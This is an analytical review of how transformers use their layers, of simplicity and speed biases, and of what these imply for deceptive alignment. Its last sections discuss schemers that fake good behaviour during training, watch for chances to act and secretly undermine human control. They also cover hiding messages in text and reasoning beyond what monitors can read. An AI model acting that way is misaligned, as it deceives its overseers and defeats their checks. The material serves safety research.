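Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that deep layers weighted earlier outputs almost uniformly, with the largest weight only about 0.2, so they barely selected among them. Their variant, which averages the change that each branch made, lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 1.7% to 8.2%. They describe the standard method as averaging running sums, but Wang and colleagues' formula already averages the separate outputs. The two groups may therefore have tested different implementations.

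Some widely used models have nonetheless adopted these designs. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses Attention Residuals, and Wang and colleagues list DeepSeek V4 among the models that use related designs. Measurements on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 may therefore not describe how the newest models use their layers.

### Why a low score need not mean unused layers

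Gahtan and colleagues give the main reason for caution. Their effective depth is a single number for how different a model's running sum is from layer to layer. They fed 10,000 passages of text to each model and compared the layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers arrange the passages in the same way relative to each other. CKA is 1 when the arrangements match, apart from rotation and scale, and 0 when they are unrelated. Their formula is

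effective depth = L / [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)],

where L is the number of layers and ρ(k) is the average similarity between layers that are k apart. This equals one divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, counting each layer paired with itself. If all the layers hold the same arrangement, effective depth is 1. If no two are alike, it is L.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and an effective depth of 1.47. A running sum gives a value below 2 even when every layer writes something completely new, so the low value doesn't show that the model uses only one or two of its layers.

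Suppose every layer adds an update of the same size, unrelated to the others. After layer 20 the running sum contains 20 updates, 10 of which were also in the sum after layer 10. The similarity between the two layers is therefore 10/20. In general, layers i and j have a similarity of i/j, where i is the earlier layer.

Now take the average for one layer. Layer 5 has similarities of 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5 with the layers before it, which average ½. The same holds for every layer after the first, because the fractions are always spread evenly between 0 and 1. So the average over all pairs of different layers is ½, while each layer has a similarity of 1 with itself. Among the L² pairs, L are of the second kind, so the overall average is

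[L + ½L(L − 1)] / L² = (L + 1) / 2L.

One divided by this is 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.94 for 32 layers, 1.98 for 80, and less than 2 for any number of layers.

The table compares this reference with Gahtan and colleagues' measurements. The last column is approximate, because they report the values for untrained models as rounded fractions of depth.

| Model | Layers | Reference | Trained model | Same model with random weights |
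|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 1.1 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 40 | 1.95 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 1.96 | 2.30 | not reported |

Fifteen of the sixteen models measured fell below the reference, by 21% to 44%. The exception was Gemma 3 12B, where the first word of each text has unusually large activations. It also fell below the reference once every word's activations were rescaled to the same length. Models with random weights also score between 1 and 2, although they cannot have learned to ignore their layers.

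To explain the remaining gap, Gahtan and colleagues recalculated the reference with more realistic assumptions. Using the updates' measured sizes and keeping the starting vector did not close the gap. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the predicted value fell below the observed one in every model. They therefore attribute most of the gap to correlated updates, where different layers change the running sum in similar ways. Iterative refinement would produce such correlations, and a layer whose update repeats the direction of an earlier one may still be needed to move the running sum far enough.

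Effective depth does not measure composition depth. It is 1.94 both for a network that carries out a 30-step procedure, one step per layer, and for a network in which 30 layers vote independently, provided that the layers write unrelated results of equal size. Gahtan and colleagues warn against using it as a capability score or a guide to pruning. Among the Qwen3.5 models, those with a lower ratio of effective to total depth tended to score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, although the larger models are often deeper as well.

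### Average cases and hard cases

A model may need a layer for some inputs even if removing it has little effect on the average score. Csordás and colleagues note that when Gromov and others removed half of a model's layers, MMLU scores barely changed but performance on maths fell. Other studies that skipped layers, swapped them or ran them in parallel also found mathematical tasks more sensitive to these changes than other tasks.

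Part of this difference may come from the form of the test, since a multiple-choice answer depends on a single choice while a maths solution can run to hundreds of words. Suppose pruning adds a 0.2% chance of a fatal mistake on each word, independently of the others. A one-word answer would almost never be affected, but 45% of 300-word solutions would contain at least one mistake. The drop in maths scores therefore shows that the removed layers mattered, but not that the problems needed more steps of computation per word.

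Late layers also do work that accuracy doesn't measure. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.6 in the middle of the network and 0.9 at the end, its top choice stays the same, but its training loss on that word falls from 0.51 to 0.11. Csordás and colleagues call it wasteful to use half the network to adjust probabilities, since many practical tasks depend only on the top few words. But these adjustments are still useful for reducing the training loss.

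The late layers' work is probably most useful when the next word is uncertain. The small arithmetic models used more of their layers on the answers when they did not also have to predict the questions, which were unpredictable. Csordás and colleagues think that modelling uncertain text takes up capacity the models could otherwise use for computation. This evidence is indirect because the experiment did not remove late layers and compare the damage on certain and uncertain words.

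Deeper models do perform better overall. In a regression on 132 publicly available base models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark scores even after accounting for width. The models differ in many other ways, including their training data, so this is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues' controlled comparison.

The hardest possibility to rule out is that a layer matters only in rare cases. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect of skipping each layer, which can reveal a layer that matters only occasionally, but most of their measurements used ten prompts. If a late layer is essential for one problem in a hundred, about 90% of random samples of ten problems will include none that need it.

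## Is a preference for few layers a bias toward simplicity or toward speed?

Small transformers often memorise answers before they learn to work them out in steps, and plain image classifiers separate their categories at about the same layer however many layers follow. Either result could come from a simplicity bias or a speed bias. The difference is that a simplicity bias would lead a network to learn a long computation if the rule behind it were short, while a speed bias would lead it to learn a long list of special cases if it could look them up quickly.

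### Short programs and fast programs

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f in some fixed programming language. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction uses program length to set a hypothesis's prior, which is its probability before any data arrive. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) uses a form of this theory in which the prior of f is proportional to 2^(−K(f)), so each extra bit of K(f) halves the prior.

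Kolmogorov complexity, K, does not depend on running time. A short program can print the first billion digits of π, but it has to run for a long time. A record of 1,000 coin tosses usually needs a program of about 1,000 bits, but that program runs quickly because it only has to print the record. Charles Bennett called the running time of a near-shortest program for a string its logical depth, which is high for the digits of π and low for the coin tosses.

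Leonid Levin's time-bounded complexity is a program's length in bits plus log₂ t, where t is the number of steps it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) makes a similar trade between length and time. On Levin's measure, a 100-bit program that runs for a million steps scores about 120, while a 115-bit program that runs for a thousand steps scores about 125, so the slower program has the lower complexity.

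Doubling the running time adds only one bit to the penalty, so an 80-step solution is penalised four bits more than a five-step one. Their description lengths will usually differ by much more than four bits, so a speed bias in this technical sense would rarely decide between them.

Speed has two meanings for circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates in which each needs the output of the one before. A machine that evaluates one gate at a time takes as many steps as the circuit's size, while a parallel machine that can evaluate any number of gates at once takes only as many steps as its depth. Composition depth corresponds to circuit depth, so low composition depth makes a solution fast only on the parallel machine.

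### The fixed-compute objection

A standard network runs every layer on every input. Llama 3.1 70B sends each token through all 80 layers, whether the answer is ready at layer 10 or layer 75. A network that finds the answer early uses as many multiplications as one of the same size that finds it late, and if the two make the same predictions, they have the same loss. The gradient is the derivative of that loss, so it doesn't push the network to finish early to save computation.

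Weight decay penalizes the size of the weights, not computation time. In Boix-Adsera's calculation for linear residual networks, the way to multiply a number by 10 with the smallest penalty was to spread the multiplication over all 54 blocks, even though a layer that does nothing can have weights of zero.

Some networks can stop early, such as the looped transformer that Musat analyses, which applies the same block repeatedly until one neuron triggers a halt. A shorter computation saves time in this network, but neither the loss nor the weight penalty includes the number of passes, so a designer would have to add an explicit penalty for each one.

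A preference for few layers in an ordinary network could at most be a preference for fewer sequential steps, not for less computation.

### The parity of 16 bits

A shallow solution is not necessarily a simple one. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and an XOR gate computes the parity of two bits. A tree of 15 XOR gates can compute the parity of 16 bits in 4 levels, with 8 gates in the first level, then 4, 2 and 1.

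Two levels of gates are enough to compute the parity of 16 bits if AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs and each bit is also available in negated form. Each AND gate outputs 1 for one odd-parity pattern, and a single OR gate outputs 1 if any AND gate does. Half of the 65,536 patterns have odd parity, so the formula has 32,768 AND gates. No AND gate can cover several patterns, because a gate that ignored one bit would also output 1 for the pattern with that bit flipped, which has the opposite parity.

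The formula has half as many levels as the tree but over 2,000 times as many gates, so its gate-by-gate description is also far longer. Jacot (2025), *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, notes that if every gate is an AND, OR or NOT with at most two inputs, there are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, so about T log₂(3T²) bits are enough to specify one. Each XOR takes four such gates, so the tree has 60 gates and needs at most about 800 bits. The formula needs about 524,000 of these gates, and the bound is about 21 million bits.

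With two-input gates, the formula is deeper than the tree. An AND of 16 inputs takes 4 levels and an OR of 32,768 inputs takes 15, so the formula needs 19 levels and the tree needs 12. Depth therefore depends on what a single gate can compute.

However, both circuits compute the same function, and K is a property of the function. The function's shortest program is something like "add the bits and report whether the total is odd". A preference between two networks that agree on every input is therefore not a bias toward functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. The preference affects which function the network learns only if the two solutions disagree on some inputs outside the training data. For example, a table that stores the answers for only half of the 65,536 patterns could disagree with a parity circuit on the rest.

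### Where few layers and a short description agree

Suppose the task is to decide whether more than eight of the 16 bits are 1. A single neuron can add the bits and compare the total with eight. The rule is short and takes one step to compute. A circuit that adds the bits in pairs would be deeper but no simpler.

Parity is also shallow and simple if the units are neurons instead of logic gates. If c is the number of ones, the sum

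ReLU(c) − 2 ReLU(c − 1) + 2 ReLU(c − 2) − … − 2 ReLU(c − 15)

goes up by one and down by one in turn as c increases, so it is 0 when c is even and 1 when c is odd. The table compares this solution with the others, leaving out the final sum over neurons.

| Solution | Units | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of XOR gates | 15 | 4 |
| AND gates feeding one OR gate | 32,769 | 2 |
| Tree of ReLU neurons, two for each XOR | 30 | 4 |
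| One layer of ReLU neurons that uses the count | 16 | 1 |

The huge size of shallow parity circuits thus depends on their use of AND and OR gates, and it doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, point out that for threshold or ReLU gates with binary inputs, earlier work had shown a large advantage only for three layers over two. They construct a family of functions that a ReLU network with n + 1 layers and constant width computes exactly, while any network with d layers of width w needs w^d to be at least a constant times 2ⁿ. Ignoring the constant, if n is 60, a network with 6 layers needs about 1,000 neurons per layer and one with 3 layers needs about a million.

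But this result holds only for exact outputs. Krishnan and Mossel note that threshold circuits of constant depth and modest size can compute the same functions to extremely high precision. Real networks only approximate their targets, so it is unclear how often a shallow solution has to be much larger than a deep one.

Parity is also unusual in how clearly it separates these measures of complexity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists rival definitions of a simple function, including few straight pieces in the boundary between categories, low frequency and few parameters. Paren argues that they all measure something like the information needed to describe the function, and are probably highly correlated except in carefully constructed cases. This would explain why most experiments can't distinguish a preference for few layers from a preference for short descriptions.

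### What small weights measure

If training favours small weights, the kind of complexity it tends to keep low depends on whether the network can reuse its layers. For ReLU residual networks, Jacot defines a rough complexity R by multiplying the size of each weight by how strongly the output responds to it, then adding up the products. Jacot argues heuristically that one can remove all but about R²/ε² of the connections while changing the output by only about ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 10,000 connections would remain.

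Jacot then proves, for a stricter version of R and functions that are hard to approximate, that a network with the smallest possible complexity corresponds to a circuit with at most the square of the minimum number of gates. Jacot only suggests that ordinary training approximately minimises this complexity.

Circuit size combines simplicity and speed, because a circuit with few gates has a short description and runs quickly on a machine that evaluates one gate at a time. Jacot notes that the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for the shortest program when that program takes many more steps than its length. For example, a program that applies a rule 10,000 times contains the rule once, but a circuit needs 10,000 copies of it. Similarly, a network whose layers don't share weights has to store a separate copy of the rule for every repetition.

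One of Jacot's bounds uses a different measure of size, which charges more for depth. For a circuit with n₁, n₂, … gates in its layers, it is

(n₁^(2/3) + n₂^(2/3) + …)^(3/2).

For 800 gates, this measure is about 1,130 with 2 equal layers and about 2,260 with 8. Jacot thinks the exponent is probably an artefact of the proof. Even if the preference for few layers is real, it is weak compared with the difference in size between the parity circuits. If each gate in the original circuits counts as one unit, the measure is about 27 for the XOR tree and about 33,000 for the two-level formula.

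Musat's looped transformer can reuse its weights, so repeating a computation doesn't increase its weight norm. Musat proves that, if the weights have a fixed precision, the smallest weight norm with which the transformer can compute f approaches K(f)/log₂ K(f), measured in units of the smallest nonzero weight. A function whose shortest program is a million bits long would need about 50,000 such weights, whether the program runs for ten steps or ten billion.

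In this setting, weight decay favours short descriptions regardless of speed. But the result concerns only the best possible weights, and Musat does not analyse whether training finds them. The result also doesn't mean that randomly chosen weights follow Solomonoff's prior. Musat shows that when the weights of very large looped networks are independent random draws, either almost none of the networks have a small norm or almost none ever produce an output.

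### Random labels as evidence for simplicity

One could use the number of layers as a measure of complexity for a network. The best evidence for this is that effective depth, as Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul measure it, rises when a network is trained on random labels, which have no short description.

But random labels require a large network, and a deep one only if its layers are narrow. By Jacot's count of possible circuits, most functions of 16 bits need more than 2,600 gates, compared with 60 for parity. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) also reports that the number of gates a typical function needs grows exponentially with the number of bits. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a network with l hidden layers of n + 2^(n−1)/l + 1 neurons each can express every function of n bits. The table applies this formula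 to 16 bits.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,785 | 32,785 |
| 4 | 8,209 | 32,836 |
| 16 | 2,065 | 33,040 |

An arbitrary function can use a few wide layers or many narrow ones, with little change in total size. In the main networks that Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul study, all hidden layers have the same width, so a network can use more neurons to fit the labels only by using more layers. They explain one assumption behind their bound by saying that fitting more random labels typically takes more capacity. Extra width also adds capacity. The researchers also stress that effective depth is a property of a network and not of the function it computes, since two networks with different effective depths can compute the same function.

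The experiments on two-step questions are stronger evidence against depth as a measure of simplicity. Storing every answer separately is shallow but takes much more space than storing the facts and combining them. The small transformers found the larger, shallower solution first, which is like learning the AND-OR formula before the XOR tree. They switched to the more compact solution much later, possibly because of weight decay. The early preference is therefore not for short descriptions, though the late one may be.

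A useful test would repeat the random-label experiment with networks of several widths. If random labels no longer raised the effective depth once the layers were wide enough, the original result would be due to the size of the layers. If they still raised it, the case for a simplicity bias measured in layers would be much stronger.

### A limited number of steps

The argument for a speed bias is that a network's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can take before producing an output. A language model can also benefit from finishing a computation early. In an 80-layer model, later words can use a result from layer 20 in 60 further layers, but one from layer 75 in only five. A solution with fewer steps could therefore lower the loss on later words, in which case gradient descent would tend to favour it even though it saves no computation.

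This argument avoids the fixed-compute objection, and some evidence fits it. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had almost no effect on later words, as one would expect if the results those words need were ready by the middle of the network.

But in the Qwen 2.5 models that Hu and colleagues measured, layers began to strengthen the running sum at a later point in deeper models. If finishing early had a large benefit, the deeper models should have finished at about the same layer as the shallower ones and used the extra layers for something else. The argument also can't explain why the image classifiers separated their categories early, since they had no later words to predict.

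The transformers that learned to track rearrangements are also evidence against a speed bias, because they did not learn the shallowest method even where it was possible in theory. They did not use the longest chains either, so a mild preference for fewer steps is still possible.

Looped networks would provide a better test because repeated steps need no extra weights. Researchers could train a looped network and an ordinary one on a task with both a short route and a long one. A bias toward short descriptions would make the looped network more likely to use many steps, while a speed bias would make both networks use the short route. In the arithmetic experiments of Csordás and colleagues, the model that reuses its layers tended most strongly to do later steps in later layers. This result counts somewhat against a speed bias, but the experiment did not include both a known short route and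 a known long one.

### Activation functions, starting weights and training time

The preference could also be a by-product of how researchers build and train networks. The strongest argument for this is that a different set-up can lead to a different solution to the same task. In the s + ab model, for example, the shallow route supplies nearly all of the answer only when the deep weights start small.

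Changing the activation function (the nonlinear function between layers) also changes what a network learns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the usual simplicity bias to the ReLU activation function. It measures complexity by how much a network's output varies along straight lines between training examples, regardless of how many layers the network has. An output that rises from 0 to 1 once has a variation of 1, while one that switches between 0 and 1 ten times has a variation of 10.

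Teney and colleagues trained new activation functions for particular datasets, then froze them and trained fresh networks with them. On image classification, the learned functions were almost the same as the standard ones. On regression tasks and tabular data, they improved accuracy by helping the networks learn more complex solutions. On some small algorithmic tasks, they removed the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. So at least some of these delays come from a mismatch between the network and the task, rather than from gradient descent itself.

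The same effect appears in transformers. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the functions inside the attention and feed-forward layers but kept the width, depth and learning rate they had tuned for the standard model. One task was nested arithmetic with up to three operations, such as (2 − (6 − 1)) × 3, where each operation needs the result of the one inside it. The modified transformer learned this task two to three times as fast as the standard model and generalised better. Most of the new designs did not help on other tasks, and many did worse than the standard model.

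Even a function that has a short description and takes few steps to compute may be hard for a transformer to learn. The sensitivity of a function at some input is the number of single-bit changes that flip its output. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that on long enough inputs, randomly initialised transformers always compute functions with zero sensitivity at some input. The function FIRST, which returns the first bit, has a sensitivity of 1 everywhere, because flipping that bit, and no other, changes the output. The paper predicts that transformers should effectively be unable to learn FIRST, though its proof covers only random weights.

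This preference also varies between architectures. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers favoured low-sensitivity functions more than LSTMs did. Paren compared transformers with plain fully connected networks on parity tasks in which about half of the input bits determine the label and the network must learn which ones. With 20 input bits there are 184,756 possible sets of 10, so fewer than 18 bits are enough to specify the right one. The transformers nevertheless struggled as the number of input bits grew, while the fully connected networks improved steadily with more data. Paren's transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used different regularisation, so architecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

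Paren also found that the amount of training affects which functions a transformer learns. A larger transformer with 240,000 examples and 20,000 training steps did worse than a smaller one with 8,000 examples and 10,000 steps. At the batch size Paren gives, the smaller one was trained on each example about 320 times and the larger one about 21 times. Paren attributes the worse result to slower training, because accuracy on the training examples was also low with large datasets. Researchers who looked only at the final accuracy could mistake this delay for a fixed preference.

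The best reply is that a preference caused by the set-up is still an inductive bias, since the term covers any tendency to pick some solutions over others. Some of these tendencies are quite general. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that in very wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias toward functions that give the same answer for nearly all inputs. A function that is simple in this sense therefore doesn't have to come from a network that uses few layers. Parity is as far from simple as possible by this measure, because it gives each answer for exactly half of its inputs.

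The by-product view would be wrong if the shallow solution kept winning across many starting scales, activation functions, normalisation methods and training lengths. The results so far suggest that it does not, since longer training led small transformers to combine facts, and DepthBench found that new residual connections made later layers depend more on earlier ones. But these experiments changed different things on different tasks, and none varied the whole set-up on a single task with known short and long routes.

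## What does this imply for claims that training disfavours long hidden reasoning?

Some AI safety researchers have argued that a bias toward speed would make one kind of dangerous model less likely. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term deceptive alignment for the case where a hypothetical model has learned an aim different from the one its training rewards, and behaves well during training so that training will not change that aim. Others call such a model a schemer.

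Their example is a robot that moves around a small grid for five rounds. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it aims to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the robot only after the first two rounds. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its aim and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of those rounds, it can go to B in the remaining three.

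A schemer has more to work out than a model that wants what training rewards. It must do the task, find out what training rewards and watch for a chance to pursue its own aim. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the total computation is fixed, this extra reasoning leaves less for the task, so an explicit or implicit penalty on time would seem to count against deceptive models.

A preference for solutions with few sequential steps could act as a penalty on long hidden reasoning, but it would work against schemers only if their extra reasoning takes up steps that the task needs and recurs on most inputs, and if training discourages it strongly enough to matter.

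### Speed against simplicity

Hubinger and colleagues also gave a reason why a simplicity bias might favour deception. A model whose goal is exactly what training rewards has to store a full description of that goal in its weights, whereas a deceptive model can store a simpler goal and infer from its surroundings what training rewards.

In a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger adds that a huge number of long-term aims would lead to the same good behaviour in training, so some of them are probably very simple. He argues that the deceptive model needs more computation but no more weights, because its conclusions about training are only in its activations. He says speed in machine learning is usually "more of a hard cap than a soft bias", since a network's size limits how long it can compute. This agrees with the fixed-compute objection.

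In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith leans towards the view that training would penalise the extra reasoning more than it would reward a simpler aim. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers and at most 10,000 steps in sequence, which spends ten steps deciding to behave well before it starts useful work. The decision uses 0.1% of the computation. He assumes that a simpler aim saves at most a million of the network's trillion parameters, or 0.0001%. The share of computation used is 1,000 times larger than the share of parameters saved, and he finds it strange to expect the parameter saving to matter more.

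That comparison depends on how much extra computation counts the same as one extra parameter under gradient descent, which nobody has measured. On Levin's measure, 0.1% more time adds about 0.0014 bits. A million parameters add at least a million bits if each takes at least one bit, so the preference for simplicity would be far stronger than the preference for speed. Carlsmith calls his calculation "very initial and hazy" and says that other factors, such as when training stops, could matter much more than either effect.

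*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* also argues that speed pressure counts against deception, but its author disagrees with Hubinger about how much speed matters in practice. Carlsmith reports that one reason Hubinger doubts it matters much is that developers keep building larger models, which have more computation available and so can use simpler, slower algorithms.

A speed bias could also favour models that pursue an easy substitute for the intended goal, which is why Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty a "double-edged sword". Humans, for example, care directly about food and pain, which takes much less thought than working out how each action affects the spread of their genes.

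### Does the extra reasoning need its own steps?

Carlsmith's 0.1% assumes that the model finishes its decision before it starts the task. He acknowledges that a model might do some of this reasoning in parallel with the task. A transformer layer has many attention heads and thousands of neurons that work in parallel, so a chain of ten steps could use part of the network's width without lengthening the computation. If it took 1% of the width for 0.1% of the depth, it would use 0.001% of the computation.

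A schemer's good behaviour depends on its decision to behave well, so the behaviour and the decision are not fully independent. But the network could work out the answer to the task while it decides whether to give it, and combine the answer with the decision near the end.

Some evidence suggests that language models do not always work through the steps of a problem in layer order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tested questions that require chaining several facts. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the question's last word in an earlier layer than the first intermediate fact became readable at the question's subject. The model could have guessed the answer from familiar associations, so this doesn't prove that the steps ran in parallel.

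The small transformers that learned to track rearrangements also avoided long chains by combining steps in groups. Reasoning about training may not split up this way. However, the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B hardly depend on each other, so some models may have spare depth as well as spare width. The premise that hidden reasoning leaves fewer steps for the task is a conjecture, and it looks weakest for short chains.

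### Does it recur on every input?

Carlsmith separates extra reasoning into deciding to behave well in training, checking whether the time has come to act, and secretly undermining human control in the meantime. The first always reaches the same conclusion, so a model could store that conclusion instead of working it out each time. Carlsmith notes that storing it would take up parameters, so the model would compute less but be more complex. Training might also keep the conclusion and remove the aim that led to it.

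A transformer can reuse a result within a text without storing it in its weights, because attention lets it retrieve the result when processing later words. If it makes the ten-step decision once per 1,000 words, the decision's share of the computation falls from 0.1% to 0.0001%, not counting the lookup. The lower share equals Carlsmith's figure for the share of parameters that a simpler aim would save.

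The result of checking for opportunities is harder to reuse, since it depends on the situation. Carlsmith expects the check to take considerable reasoning if people monitor the model closely and set traps for it. Undermining human control would take more, because the model would have to keep its cover stories consistent. Hubinger and colleagues think that on complex tasks, spotting an opportunity could take little reasoning compared with the task itself, but neither they nor Carlsmith offer measurements.

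### Does training act against it?

The gradient does not penalise a computation that leaves the loss unchanged. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes two ways speed could matter. Extra reasoning might lower the reward by using capacity that the task needs, or gradient descent might favour fast solutions even when the reward is the same.

The first way works only if capacity is scarce. Language models never predict text perfectly, so freed capacity probably always has some use, but the gain from 0.1% more capacity may be tiny.

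The short-path findings concern the second way. The s + ab model learns a chain of steps slowly when the intermediate results are useless at first. This delays the learning of a new chain but doesn't remove one that already lowers the loss. How much it delays scheming depends on which parts of the reasoning the model already has. Hubinger argues in the talk that the model will already be able to plan and will already understand its training, since both help with ordinary tasks. A single change, from short-term to long-term aims, would then be enough to produce deception, though this is a conjecture. If he is right, the parts of the chain are useful separately and the short-path bias would hardly delay scheming.

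The same bias could also delay learning the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues argue that gradient descent tends to develop processes that depend on few others before those that depend on many. They conclude that a model might learn to pursue simple substitutes first and the intended goal later, if at all.

Weight decay is a more direct source of pressure. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a common form of weight decay shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000 at each step. A weight that does not affect the loss falls to about 5% of its size after 300,000 steps. This could erode a check for an opportunity that never arises during training, if the check has weights of its own. It would not erode the reasoning that makes the model behave well, because the loss depends on that reasoning.

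Whatever its source, the bias seems small compared with a real improvement in loss, since small transformers eventually learned to combine facts when that worked better than memorising. But a successful schemer and a well-aligned model could have the same loss, and then even a weak bias could determine which one training produces, if training is precise enough for such a small difference to matter.

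### How many steps fit in one pass?

Xu (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many planning steps language models can take without writing anything down. The models had to find paths through graphs, and those that Xu trained received feedback only on the final answer. Tiny transformers trained from scratch found strategies of up to three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt.

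A strategy that a model learned with at most five steps in training worked for up to eight at test time, so at least part of the limit comes from what training finds rather than what the layers can compute. This is the closest thing to a measured pressure against hidden chains, and it fits the s + ab model, but the evidence is about graph problems, not reasoning about aims.

The result also shows that "step" is ambiguous in Carlsmith's estimate, where ten steps take about one layer out of 1,000. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and learned five planning steps, so each step may take up to about 13 layers. Ten such steps could need up to 128 layers, twice as many as the model has. Depending on what counts as a step, hidden reasoning could therefore use a negligible share of a model's layers or require more than it has.

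Ordinary training on text may produce even less hidden reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that required following one link and then recalling a birth year. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did clearly better than the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing, reaching about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the question came with 500 tokens of background text.

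Failures of this kind do not always mean that a network has too few layers. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that depth strictly limits the number of implicit steps, but also describes work that traced many failures to a first step that finished too late. Rerunning part of the computation corrected some of these failures.

Other studies looked at how far ahead models plan. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming words from a model's internal activations. For the next two words, the top five guesses included the correct word more than half the time, but models planned further ahead only in tasks with a regular structure, such as parity. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that unwritten planning in the Qwen 3 models increased with model size, so the current limits may not hold for larger models.

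### Serial depth

These experiments measure what particular models do, whereas *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) sets an upper limit on what an architecture could do. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between points that people can interpret. In a standard language model, those points are the words it reads and writes.

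Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers in pairs takes three steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth of 4,490 steps for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's depth.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

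depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the number of activations per word and S the length of the text in tokens. With 80 layers, 8,192 activations and 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 86 steps and the total is 6,880. Most of these steps go into adding long lists of numbers, which is why the total is so much larger than the handful of planning steps in Xu's experiments.

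The table applies the two groups' rules for different designs to this example.

| How the model reasons | Longest opaque chain |
|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 6,880 |
| Runs all its layers four times for each token | 27,520 |
| Feeds 1,000 internal vectors back to itself instead of text | 6.9 million |
| Stores internal vectors in a memory that persists between sessions | No fixed limit |

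A model's measured opaque serial depth depends on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studies a model that drafts many words at once and revises them repeatedly. The model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can.

Sheffield and colleagues found that opaque depth has grown slowly in openly available models and is at most 17,000 in those that reason in writing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's written reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They consider greater depth a possible cause, but the evidence is inconclusive.

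Serial depth limits how much a model could compute without writing anything down. It does not measure how much of that capacity a trained model uses, so a low serial depth does not by itself support the claim that training disfavours hidden reasoning.

### Reasoning in writing

A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning runs its layers 1,000 times in sequence, and each run can use the text from the earlier ones. In the 80-layer example, the whole chain can be about 6.9 million operations long, even though no opaque stretch exceeds 6,880. A bias toward few steps within one pass therefore does little to stop a model from reasoning at length about its training. The important question is then whether people can recognise that reasoning in the text.

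People may not always be able to follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that deliberate fine-tuning would eventually make a model do so. Sheffield and colleagues' measure counts written reasoning as interpretable even if training has gradually garbled it, because they want developers to be able to calculate depth before training starts.

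Developers can create speed pressure by penalising long written reasoning. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure and making them plan in text that people can read. These measures can conflict, because a model under pressure to write less may do more of the work inside its layers. Sheffield and colleagues describe earlier research in which researchers trained models to compress several written steps into one forward pass.
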